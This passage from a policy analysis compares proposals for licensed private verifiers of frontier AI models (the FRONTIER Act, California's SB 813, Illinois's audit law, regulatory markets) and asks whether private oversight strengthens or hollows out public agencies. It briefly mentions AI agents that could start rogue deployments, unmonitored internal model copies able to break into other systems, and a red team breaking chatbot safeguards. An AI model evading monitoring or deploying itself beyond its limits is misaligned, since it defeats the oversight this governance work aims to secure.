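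California officials will learn less from verifiers than their federal counterparts would under the FRONTIER Act. A designated verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but those reports won't necessarily include what it found at any developer. Auditors must keep their full reports for at least ten years, which would help an investigator who already had a reason to look.

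SB 813 lost most of its legal protection for developers who hire private verifiers as it moved through the legislature. Under an early version, if an approved private body had certified an AI model that later caused harm, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this protection as "civil immunity". Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. Mondaq considers the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

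Several versions of the bill would also have created a California commission on AI standards and safety, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but the signed law does not. In one version, the commission would have supplied technical expertise on AI and charged verifiers fees to cover its costs. In a later one, it would have set a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard for auditors to use, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law gives the remaining work to the existing agency, which will convene working groups to help identify standards. A commission that wrote standards every year would have had to employ more people who understood them than an agency that mainly processes applications.

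The software industry group BSA objected to SB 813 from the opposite direction, arguing that legislators should work out where independent verification is necessary before they set up a system for governing verifiers. It warned that such a system could create an expectation that everyone needs a verifier. That worry seems fair for ordinary business software, but it is weaker for frontier models because outside evaluators already examine them without any public check on the evaluators' competence.

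On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for the rules on designating verifiers from January 2028 up to May 2027. The order also directed the agency to recommend by 16 November whether verifiers should work on site at frontier developers and check their safety frameworks and risk reports, and whether the state should require a government-verified "kill switch". On-site verifiers would resemble METR's team at Anthropic, except that the state would have vetted them.

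### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires the major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state.

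Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor, and the law does little to define who is qualified to be one. Mondaq describes California, which acted two months after Illinois, as the first state to regulate who may audit AI. Illinois does not license auditors, so it has no licence to deny or revoke if an auditor is incompetent or careless. Because it needs no licensing office, the state also has one less reason to hire people who understand frontier models.

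Illinois requires developers to buy audits from a profession it barely regulates. California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Many of the same companies operate in both states, and a developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an auditor registered in California, but it doesn't have to.

Connecticut is starting smaller, with a pilot. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed the state's broad AI law, SB 5, although the technology trade group CCIA had asked for a veto. A state could learn from a pilot what it needs to know before it relies on verifiers, provided its own officials take part in the work.

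### A gap at Larkfield

Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary developer, has grown into the top tier. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises that staff will monitor every copy of its newest model. Its verifier discovers that nobody monitors the copies that Larkfield's own engineers use, and that those copies could break into other companies' systems.

If the FRONTIER Act were in force as introduced, the finding would travel quickly:

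- On the first day, the verifier sends its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary.
- Within 14 days, Larkfield tells the verifier how it will fix the problem.
- Within another week, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the fix is adequate.
- Within 30 days of the report, Larkfield sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted report. The US Attorney General gets a copy, as do state attorneys general who have opted in.

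The verifier could not order Larkfield to do anything. Because Larkfield broke its own framework, the US Attorney General could sue for an injunction and up to $1 million per day of violation. A state attorney general who had opted in could do the same. If the verifier decided the risk was catastrophic and imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

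Officials would have a harder time if Larkfield had never promised to monitor those copies, because it would then have kept to its framework, even though the framework was poor. The verifier would recommend a change and Larkfield would have to describe its response, but the bill leaves later regulations to set when corrective action becomes compulsory. Unless the danger was imminent, the Under Secretary's best option might be to tighten the minimum requirements for every developer, which takes time and expert staff.

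Under the Illinois law, Larkfield's auditor would come once a year. If the gap opened in April, a month after the audit, the next scheduled audit would be 11 months away. A federal verifier would have to report at least every six months, and within a week of finding that an earlier favourable verdict no longer held. If the Illinois auditor found the gap, it would tell Larkfield, its client, and state lawyers could act if the gap broke Illinois law. If the auditor missed it, the state would have no licence to revoke and might have no one on staff who could show that a competent auditor would have found it.

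### Can states go further than Washington?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt, or override, much of what the states have done. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets. California's new register might survive because it regulates auditors, while the preemption clause concerns obligations on developers.

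Industry argues that without preemption, fifty sets of rules would be costly and inconsistent. A developer might indeed have to pay for several overlapping audits of the same model. But preemption would also weaken public capacity by giving states less reason to hire their own technical staff. If the new federal office were weak, no state agency could make up for it. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but they could not change the rules.

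Trahan has since changed her mind about the clause. On 19 November she released an outline that would make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws count as more protective. That could be difficult to judge. Illinois's annual audit, for example, resembles what the FRONTIER Act would require of a large developer but falls well short of what it would require of a very large one.

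Trahan had not released the new text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House with a new Democratic majority. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat there, is drafting a testing and auditing bill with its own minimum requirements (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

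### Review inside government

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to examine models itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his argument that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which the House referred to two committees.

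Under their bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check the model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

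If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects developers from an agency that never answers. It also makes understaffing visible, because each missed deadline would put an unreviewed model on the market. The FRONTIER Act creates less pressure to fix understaffing, because a verifier's reports would keep arriving on time even if nobody in the government could understand them.

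Gottheimer's bill would probably do more to build expertise inside the government, since NSA staff would examine model after model. But a secretive intelligence agency would hold that expertise, and its reviews would focus on national security. The FRONTIER Act would cover more of developers' own use of their models, which is where the break-in at Hugging Face began.

### Which tasks stay public

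| Task | What stays public | What goes to private bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Minimum requirements for frameworks under FRONTIER; identifying standards for verifiers in California | Developers write their own frameworks; FRONTIER's verifiers propose their own benchmarks |
| Collecting evidence | The NSA's reviews under Gottheimer's bill; incident reports under FRONTIER | Nearly all testing and inspection under FRONTIER and the California and Illinois laws |
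| Judging it | The NSA's recommendations; the Secretary of Commerce's findings in an emergency | Routine judgements under FRONTIER and the California and Illinois laws |
| Checking the checker | Licences under FRONTIER; registration and designation in California | Repeat assessments under FRONTIER; in Illinois, the developer's choice of auditor |
| Publishing | Final emergency orders; the yearly report on the verifier market | Audit and assessment reports under FRONTIER, which developers redact and publish |
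| Enforcing | Fines, injunctions and emergency orders under FRONTIER; conditions on release under Gottheimer's bill | Recommendations and referrals, which bind nobody |

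## Why do some argue for private verifiers?

Advocates of private verifiers argue that private bodies can oversee frontier developers better than governments can today, because they pay staff more, move faster and win more of the developers' trust. They also argue that private oversight strengthens governments in the long run by creating a profession, shared methods, a flow of evidence and a pool of experts whom agencies can later hire. They offer some evidence for the first claim and very little for the second.

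### Regulatory markets

Most of these proposals build on an idea from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In the latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), they argue that legislatures cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough. Industry standards bodies can, they say, but then private companies make choices about values that citizens should control.

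Their answer is a regulatory market, in which the government decides what regulation should achieve and private regulators compete to achieve it:

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a general principle.
2. Private regulators, for profit or not, work out how to achieve the outcome and apply for licences.
3. The government requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Each company chooses its regulator and can switch.
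4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them.
5. The government audits the regulators' results and can restrict, suspend or revoke their licences.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but, according to Hadfield and Clark, not on quality, because each must achieve the government's required outcomes to keep its licence. This holds only if the government can tell when a regulator falls short.

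Suppose the government wants to be sure that Larkfield's model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government appoints an expert group to license red-teaming companies, which attack a model to see whether its safeguards fail. At first the group applies a general principle that a company's tests must justify high confidence that even the best attacks would not get such help from the model. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and make the requirements more specific as they review more companies. Larkfield has to hire a licensed company by a set date.

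### Legal protection in exchange for oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. Dean Ball wrote it as a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verifiers, and later worked in the White House. He names *Regulatory Markets* (2023), an earlier version of Hadfield and Clark's paper, as one of his main inspirations.

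In Ball's scheme, a developer can opt in to a yearly audit by a licensed private body. In exchange, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model cannot sue the developer unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The version on his blog Hyperdimensional, *putting private governance into action*, protected developers from all tort liability in the state, meaning all lawsuits over wrongful injury.

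If a private body neglects its job, the government can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection. So if Larkfield and a rival both chose the most lenient body and the rival's model caused a disaster, Larkfield would lose its protection too. Ball wants this threat to keep developers away from lax regulators. But officials could be reluctant to revoke a licence, because that would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

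Fathom advocates for the independent verification organizations that appear in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813, though it takes no donations from AI developers or other corporations. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes Fathom's model, a regulatory market in which developers take part because a verifier's approval would help them in court, lower their insurance premiums and reassure customers.

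So far these incentives seem weak. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of its February 2026 workshop in Paris, concedes that the market has not yet appeared at scale. Panellists said developers showed too little demand for independent checks and that investors were hesitant.

### What a good private audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes what private auditors should do once developers give them access. Some of its 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and could get more of it.

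The paper has eight design principles. Auditors should cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They should examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about a public chatbot and miss a riskier model that only employees use. They also need deep but secure access, continuous monitoring, expertise and independence, rigorous methods and clear reports. Finally, they should state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four levels of assurance:

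| Level | Duration | What auditors could detect | What they would still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice | That the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
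| 3: high | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | That their monitoring tools work | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. They thought the top two levels might become feasible during 2027 if investment began quickly. METR's team inside Anthropic still does not meet level 3, which requires full access to the models, because it cannot see the models' architecture.

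Governments would have a limited role in most of these audits. They would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, but a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would do much of the supervision under government-approved standards. According to the paper, auditors at level 4 would probably need government involvement, partly to get national security information.

### Do private bodies oversee AI better now?

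Ball argues that private bodies should find it easier to recruit experts because governments have fixed pay scales and hire slowly. But he concedes in a footnote that the British and American institutes have, by most accounts, hired able people who wanted to serve the public, so he leaves hiring off his list of problems that only governments face.

Ball has better evidence that Congress underfunds oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips, has outdated computer systems and too small a budget, although both parties often support the controls. He expects philanthropists to fund private oversight more generously. CAISI's small budget fits his view, but the UK AI Security Institute's budget is several times larger, so underfunding seems to be more of an American problem than a general one.

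Ball argues that overseeing AI will require heavy use of AI, which agencies are slow to adopt. Hadfield and Clark add that even excellent engineers in government would lack the incentives and tolerance for financial risk needed to invent new tools. These are plausible generalisations about public bodies, but government's record on AI is better than they suggest. Brundage and colleagues, who also favour private auditors, note that both government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

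Developers may also share secrets more readily with a body that cannot fine them. Ball cites the Frontier Model Forum, which helps developers exchange safety information. But leading developers founded the Forum, so their trust in it is weak evidence that they would trust an independent verifier. METR's access to Anthropic is a better example. Still, developers' trust matters less where officials have a legal right to inspect, as the European AI Office does.

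### Would they leave the state stronger?

A larger auditing profession would give agencies more people to hire and more firms to consult. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme to help the profession grow quickly. Their lessons from finance, aviation, food safety and security testing are mostly about how to keep audits reliable. They don't show that agencies in those fields became more skilled because private auditors existed.

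Agencies could also adopt tools that private regulators invent. Hadfield and Clark take finance as their model, where private companies built software to help banks comply with the many new rules that followed the 2008 crisis. In 2014 the Bank of England's chief economist imagined supervisors tracking the global flow of money almost in real time. By 2021 such tools for supervisors had only been tried in some experiments. Banks probably got their tools sooner because they were paying for them, and in a regulatory market AI developers would be the ones paying.

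Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act but expects shared methods to come from the government. He wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply methods that both officials and companies respect.

Hadfield and Clark also argue that having several private regulators would give officials several sources of data, and that competing regulators would expose each other's cheating. Watching five or ten regulators should be easier than watching 1,000 companies. That would help with products that many companies make, such as AI hiring tools. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so officials might have as many verifiers to watch as there are developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators.

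The FRONTIER Act would give officials far more of this evidence than California's law does.

People sometimes move from private evaluation into government. Hadfield and Clark mention in a footnote that Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, founded the non-profit where METR began. But King expects experts from the world's AI safety institutes to help found the new verifiers, which would take skilled people out of government. Hadfield, Clark and King don't count how many people move in each direction.

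Ball says only that he expects the lessons of private governance to be useful elsewhere in American government. Hadfield and Freedman point to lasting partnerships such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. This example shows that a public agency and a private regulator can work together for a long time, but not that the agency is stronger as a result. Hadfield and Freedman also concede that industry self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules.

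All the licensing schemes need a capable state from the start. Hadfield and Clark admit that governments would still need their own technical experts, steady funding and the political will to confront the industry. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, assumes that the government is powerful enough to make companies hire a regulator.

Licensing could still lead a government to build capacity it lacked. The expert group in the bioweapons example would learn something from every application, and if its members worked for the government, the government would keep that expertise. But the legislature would have to pay for such a group, and the FRONTIER Act provides no money for one.

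Hadfield and Clark suggest that countries with few experts could rely on private regulators that richer countries have already vetted. Their citizens would be safer, but their governments would learn little about AI.

### Britain's private market

Britain has chosen to build a private market for AI assurance alongside its own institute. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. They employ about 12,500 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, though independent third-party firms make up only a small part of the market.

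The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods firms use, and accrediting the firms. It decided to start with the professionals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. It planned to convene a consortium to write a code of ethics, define the skills assurers need, and work out what information they require from their clients. It also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance tools.

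The roadmap suggests that the private sector cannot easily find the experts governments lack. British assurance firms reported trouble hiring people with the right mix of skills and struggled to get information from the companies they assessed. The firms' quality was also hard to judge. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

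The institute has not shrunk as a result, and the government announced more money for it a year after the roadmap. So a government can support private assurers without cutting funding for its own testers. But this is weak evidence that the market strengthened the institute, because the two mostly do different work. The institute studies security risks from the most advanced models, while private assurers also serve ordinary businesses that want to check, for example, whether a hiring tool is biased.

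### Political independence

A government can silence its own testers, as the Trump administration did when it halted CAISI's reports. METR, which is private, kept publishing, and the White House cannot remove its director as it removed CAISI's.

Ball worried about a different kind of political pressure. He expected groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, to lobby a central regulator for rules that would slow AI down. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing keeps any single institution from having too much power over AI oversight.

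Private evaluators could also preserve expertise while a government neglects it. If testers who left CAISI went to work at METR or Apollo Research, a later administration could hire them back instead of training new ones. This may be the best reason to think private verifiers could help the state in the long run, though nobody has yet shown that it happens.

METR's independence from politicians comes with dependence on developers. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would know little more about the company's internal systems than any other outsider. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Developers could also buy their evaluators. *Both eyes open* asks whether start-ups in the regulatory market could avoid being bought, and OpenAI has reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors.

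A law could guarantee access, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. Larkfield could then replace a verifier that criticised it, but only with another verifier. Verifiers would need a licence, though, and officials could favour applicants unlikely to embarrass them. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht warns that the government could end up choosing which private regulators exist.

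Ball tries to prevent this by giving the licensing power to a commission. Congress and the president would each appoint some of its members, and it would judge applicants on technical ability alone. This would make it harder for a president to silence a verifier, but developers would still choose which verifier to hire.

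## How could private oversight weaken a public agency?

Private oversight could weaken a public agency in six ways. Verifiers could hire away its staff, take over the tests that keep staff skilled, and hold on to evidence the agency needs. Legislators could cut its budget because verifiers seem to be doing its job, and voters could stop asking for new laws. The agency could also come to rely on verifiers so heavily that its officials are afraid to punish them. There is good evidence that a leading private AI evaluator pays more than governments do and that officials miss much of what AI evaluators learn. The evidence for lost skill and weaker demand for laws comes mostly from other fields. The effects on budgets and dependence are still largely conjecture.

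### Hiring the few people who can do the work

Few people can test a frontier model well, and governments pay them less than a private evaluator can. The UK AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). US federal pay tops out around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. METR, a private evaluator, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 in its 2026 advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and $328,000 to $579,000 in one for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. On its *Careers* page, METR calls its base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs.

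If verifiers were drawing staff and recruits away from an agency, its personnel records would show more departures after the verifiers began recruiting, many of them to the verifiers. The records would also show candidates giving the verifiers as their reason for turning the agency down. In Uganda, the NGO drew workers away from the government's health service in roughly this way. There is much less public information about staff moves in AI. AISI's *Careers* page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, but that doesn't show who hired them or whether money influenced their moves.

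AI developers probably make it harder for public agencies to hire researchers than private overseers do. People with new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. If METR closed, many of its researchers would presumably go to Anthropic or OpenAI, not to the Commerce Department. Even developers lose researchers to each other. In July, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

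Governments also turn experts away, as the White House did when it removed Collin Burns from CAISI. At the end of September, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to *Careers at CAISI*, a page from NIST, the standards institute that houses it, so METR could not have been outbidding it for recruits at that time. Conflict-of-interest rules can also cost an official more than the lower salary does. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026.

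The New York Times reported that many of the British institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some of them call a government "tour of duty". But these tours are temporary. If they lasted two years on average, the institute would lose about half its staff every year even if no private evaluator existed.

An agency could also borrow outside experts. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues for bringing them into government for short periods during a crisis, partly because keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at private-sector pay would be too expensive. Yusuf Mahmood, who wrote the America First Policy Institute's brief, proposes a part-time reserve of technologists. Under either scheme, the state could call on METR's staff, provided METR can spare them and they have no conflict of interest.

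The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more permanent solution, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a research centre outside the civil service that could pay competitive salaries. A small centre might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent ones of this kind took about 18 months to set up. The centre would be a parallel structure, but it would work for the department over the long term and on the department's goals.

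### A staffing example

Suppose an agency hires 8 evaluators a year and loses 20% of its staff each year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The agency settles at the size where as many people leave as arrive:

staff = yearly hires ÷ share who leave = 8 ÷ 0.20 = 40

The government then starts to license verifiers, and their recruiting raises the agency's annual staff losses to 35%. If the agency still hires 8 people a year, it shrinks to 34 staff after one year, about 28 after three, and eventually about 23. If licence fees pay for 6 more hires a year, it returns to 40.

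| Situation | Hires per year | Share who leave | Staff in the long run | Of whom, with five or more years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before verifiers | 8 | 20% | 40 | 13 |
| Verifiers recruit, no public response | 8 | 35% | 23 | 3 |
| Verifiers recruit, fees pay for 6 more hires | 14 | 35% | 40 | 5 |

The effect of the same recruiting depends on how the legislature responds. If fees paid for 10 extra hires instead of 6, the agency would settle at about 51, larger than before.

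The last column assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. If so, the fees restore the agency's size but not its experience, so the agency might do better to spend some of the money on raises for people it wants to keep. The FRONTIER Act would allow neither the hiring nor the raises, because its fees could cover only the cost of registering developers.

### Losing practice

Evaluators who stay at an agency may still get worse at their jobs if they stop running tests. For example, an evaluator who has seen a small change in a prompt overturn a result knows to ask about prompts when reading another evaluator's report, which someone who has only read reports may not think to do.

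Scholars of public administration call a government that hands over much of its work a "hollow state". *Governing the Hollow State* (Milward and Provan, 2000) uses the phrase as a metaphor for the growing use of third parties, often non-profits, to deliver social services and act in the state's name. *The increasingly hollow state* (Milward, 2014) explains that research in this tradition looks at how many degrees of separation lie between taxpayers' money and its final use. Most of this research concerns mental health care.

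Research on the "hollow state" is less pessimistic than the name suggests. According to Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015), governments can get reasonable performance from either companies or non-profits if arrangements are fairly stable, contracting is fairly centralised and there is enough money for the number of clients. AI evaluation fits the first condition poorly, given that Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks. But this research mostly examines whether contracted services work, rather than whether officials lose their skills. Van Slyke, drawing on Donald Kettl's work, lists skills an agency needs to manage contractors, including policy expertise, negotiation and the ability to audit a programme. An agency could keep all of these skills and still lose the ability to test AI models.

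Research on highways provides better evidence on skill. American state transport departments plan and supervise road projects but pay contractors to build them. Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed 123 officials across all 50 states and 211 contractors. Among the officials, 88% were worried about understaffing and 64% said that reliance on consultants raises costs, as did 78% of the contractors.

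The researchers then linked individual engineers in California to their projects. They measured an engineer's quality by how far his or her pay exceeded what job title and year would predict, since good engineers tend to earn raises. Projects led by an engineer at the 75th percentile of quality cost 14% less than those led by one at the 25th, a saving of about $384,000 on the median project. When the share of a district's engineers retiring in a year rose by one percentage point, average costs rose by 4.3% and projects took almost 12 days longer. The researchers estimate that California would save money by matching private salaries for its experienced engineers.

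These figures suggest that losing experienced staff is expensive, but not that outsourcing caused the losses. Staff shortages may instead lead agencies to outsource. In GAO's *Federal-Aid Highways* (2008), state departments named a lack of in-house staff and expertise as the main reason they used contractors. Of the 50 departments GAO surveyed, 38 said their staffing had stayed flat or fallen over the previous five years.

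In an interview with David Dayen of *The American Prospect*, Zachary Liscow described a "negative feedback loop" in which a department loses a worker and hires a consultant, the extra demand pushes up consultants' pay, and the higher pay draws more workers out of the department. The number of state highway officials fell by 20% between 1997 and 2020. The same loop could start in AI if an agency hired METR or Apollo Research to replace departing testers.

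Public AI testers still get plenty of practice. This spring, the British institute's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That public testers will lose practice is therefore a prediction, but it could be tested by planting errors in a verifier's report every few years and counting how many the agency's staff catch. If staff caught fewer as verifiers took over more of the testing, the worry would be justified.

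An agency could protect itself by repeating a sample of the verifiers' tests, but it would have to keep the staff who can run them. A government can lose technical skill quickly even when private verifiers are not involved. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, published in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the US government in 2025 dismissed all the employees of 18F, an in-house technology team that advised other agencies.

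### Evidence that officials never see

Verifiers often keep what they learn confidential, or have to, as METR did with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its acceleration study. METR didn't deprive the government of this evidence, which would otherwise have stayed inside Anthropic. In May, months before METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices, The New York Times reported that the British institute's researchers don't learn how leading companies train their models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) traces the problem to who builds the technology. US agencies funded the early internet and set its protocols, so they could see where it was going. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, while governments mostly watched from outside.

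Private evaluators reduce a public agency's access to evidence only if officials would otherwise have obtained that evidence themselves. A clear sign would be a developer refusing an official's request to inspect a model because METR, a private evaluator, had already inspected it. If METR refused to give officials its files, that would show that they couldn't get the evidence from METR, but not that they would have obtained it without private evaluation.

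Governments also withhold evidence. By August, CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to Ro Khanna's *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026). The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. This harms state capacity less than a verifier's secrecy does, because some officials can still read the results, but it leaves the public no better informed.

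Legislatures can require access to private files without the government building its own models. Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops, where governments decided how developers had to demonstrate safety and didn't try to run rival research programmes. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach by including a right to see verifiers' files, though someone in government would still have to understand what is in them.

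### An excuse for a smaller budget

A legislator with little money to spend may see no reason to pay public testers if private ones already examine every model. To show that this happens, researchers would need to compare agencies' budgets in places that license verifiers with those in similar places that don't, and read what legislators said when they voted.

The evidence so far is mixed. CAISI has little money and no statutory basis, but Congress had set its 2026 budget before Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators into their offices, so the companies' agreements with those evaluators can't be the cause. Politics is a more likely cause. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites the US AI Safety Institute, which the government repurposed after less than two years, as an example of how fragile public bodies can be. Britain increased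 its institute's funding while promoting a private assurance market.

The history of the FRONTIER Act looks more like crowding out, because the bill kept the private verifiers from the June draft but dropped the draft's funding for CAISI. Legislators might have made this change because they saw verifiers as a substitute for public testers, but they might instead have wanted a cheaper bill or distrusted CAISI.

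Verifiers can also bring the agency money through licence fees, as in the staffing example. If the law that creates the verifiers also establishes those fees, the agency doesn't have to argue for its budget every year.

### Less demand for law

Companies might also accept voluntary oversight to prevent laws that would give an agency more power. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this idea on environmental rules. It reports separate experiments on three groups that demand such rules: voters, activists (reached through the bird conservation group Audubon) and government officials. The experiments measured how each group responded when companies adopted voluntary programmes to limit their environmental harm.

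Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, especially when every company in the industry joined. The result for officials is the most worrying for public capacity, because one might hope that people who write and enforce rules would be harder to satisfy. But the experiments measured people's responses when they learned of a programme. A real campaign for a law can last years, and companies may break their promises in the meantime.

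Delay can weaken an agency even if the law eventually passes. In the mathematical model from Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Wallsten summarises Steven Callander's argument that policymakers regulating a new industry are in a race to learn enough to act before the industry gains enough political power to shape the rules. If they act too late, companies may already have shaped the agency's role.

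The White House accord that leading AI developers signed in September is close to the case where Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. Companies can also drop voluntary promises after those promises have reduced political pressure for regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its categorical commitment not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure as a reason.

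But legislators haven't lost interest. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill less than four weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access, and Trahan proposed tougher terms for the FRONTIER Act three days after OpenAI named its assessors. The break-in at Hugging Face may have raised demand for laws by more than the agreements lowered it. Unlike a corporate pledge, an evaluator can also publish bad news. METR's finding that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments gives legislators a reason to act, even if a press release about its access to Anthropic might persuade them to wait.

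Researchers could separate these two effects by adapting the environmental experiments. They could tell one group of legislators only that developers have embedded assessors, tell a second group what the assessors found, and tell a third group nothing, then ask all three how much they would spend on a public agency.

### Verifiers too important to punish

Suppose two licensed verifiers each cover half of the frontier developers, and officials catch one verifier hiding a developer's failed test. Revoking its licence would leave half the developers without a verifier. The other firm may not have the staff to take them on, so officials would have to choose between blocking their releases and allowing unverified ones. Sending a warning would be much easier. The verifier would know this and have less reason to be careful next time.

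No government has faced this choice with AI verifiers, because neither the federal scheme nor California's is running yet. The nearest evidence again comes from highways, where GAO found that consultants and contractors increasingly had substantial responsibility for ensuring project quality. The officials GAO interviewed believed they had sufficient tools to manage this. They may have been right, but they were not the best judges of whether they controlled the contractors, because they couldn't deliver their roads without them.

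In AI, governments already rely on private evaluators for some measurements. According to METR's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, governments use its time horizon measure, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, to inform national policy. Models will soon be too capable for the measure to distinguish between them, and METR is working on a replacement. Governments that want the new version will have to wait for METR or build their own. This dependence is mild, since METR publishes its results and holds no licence that a government could revoke.

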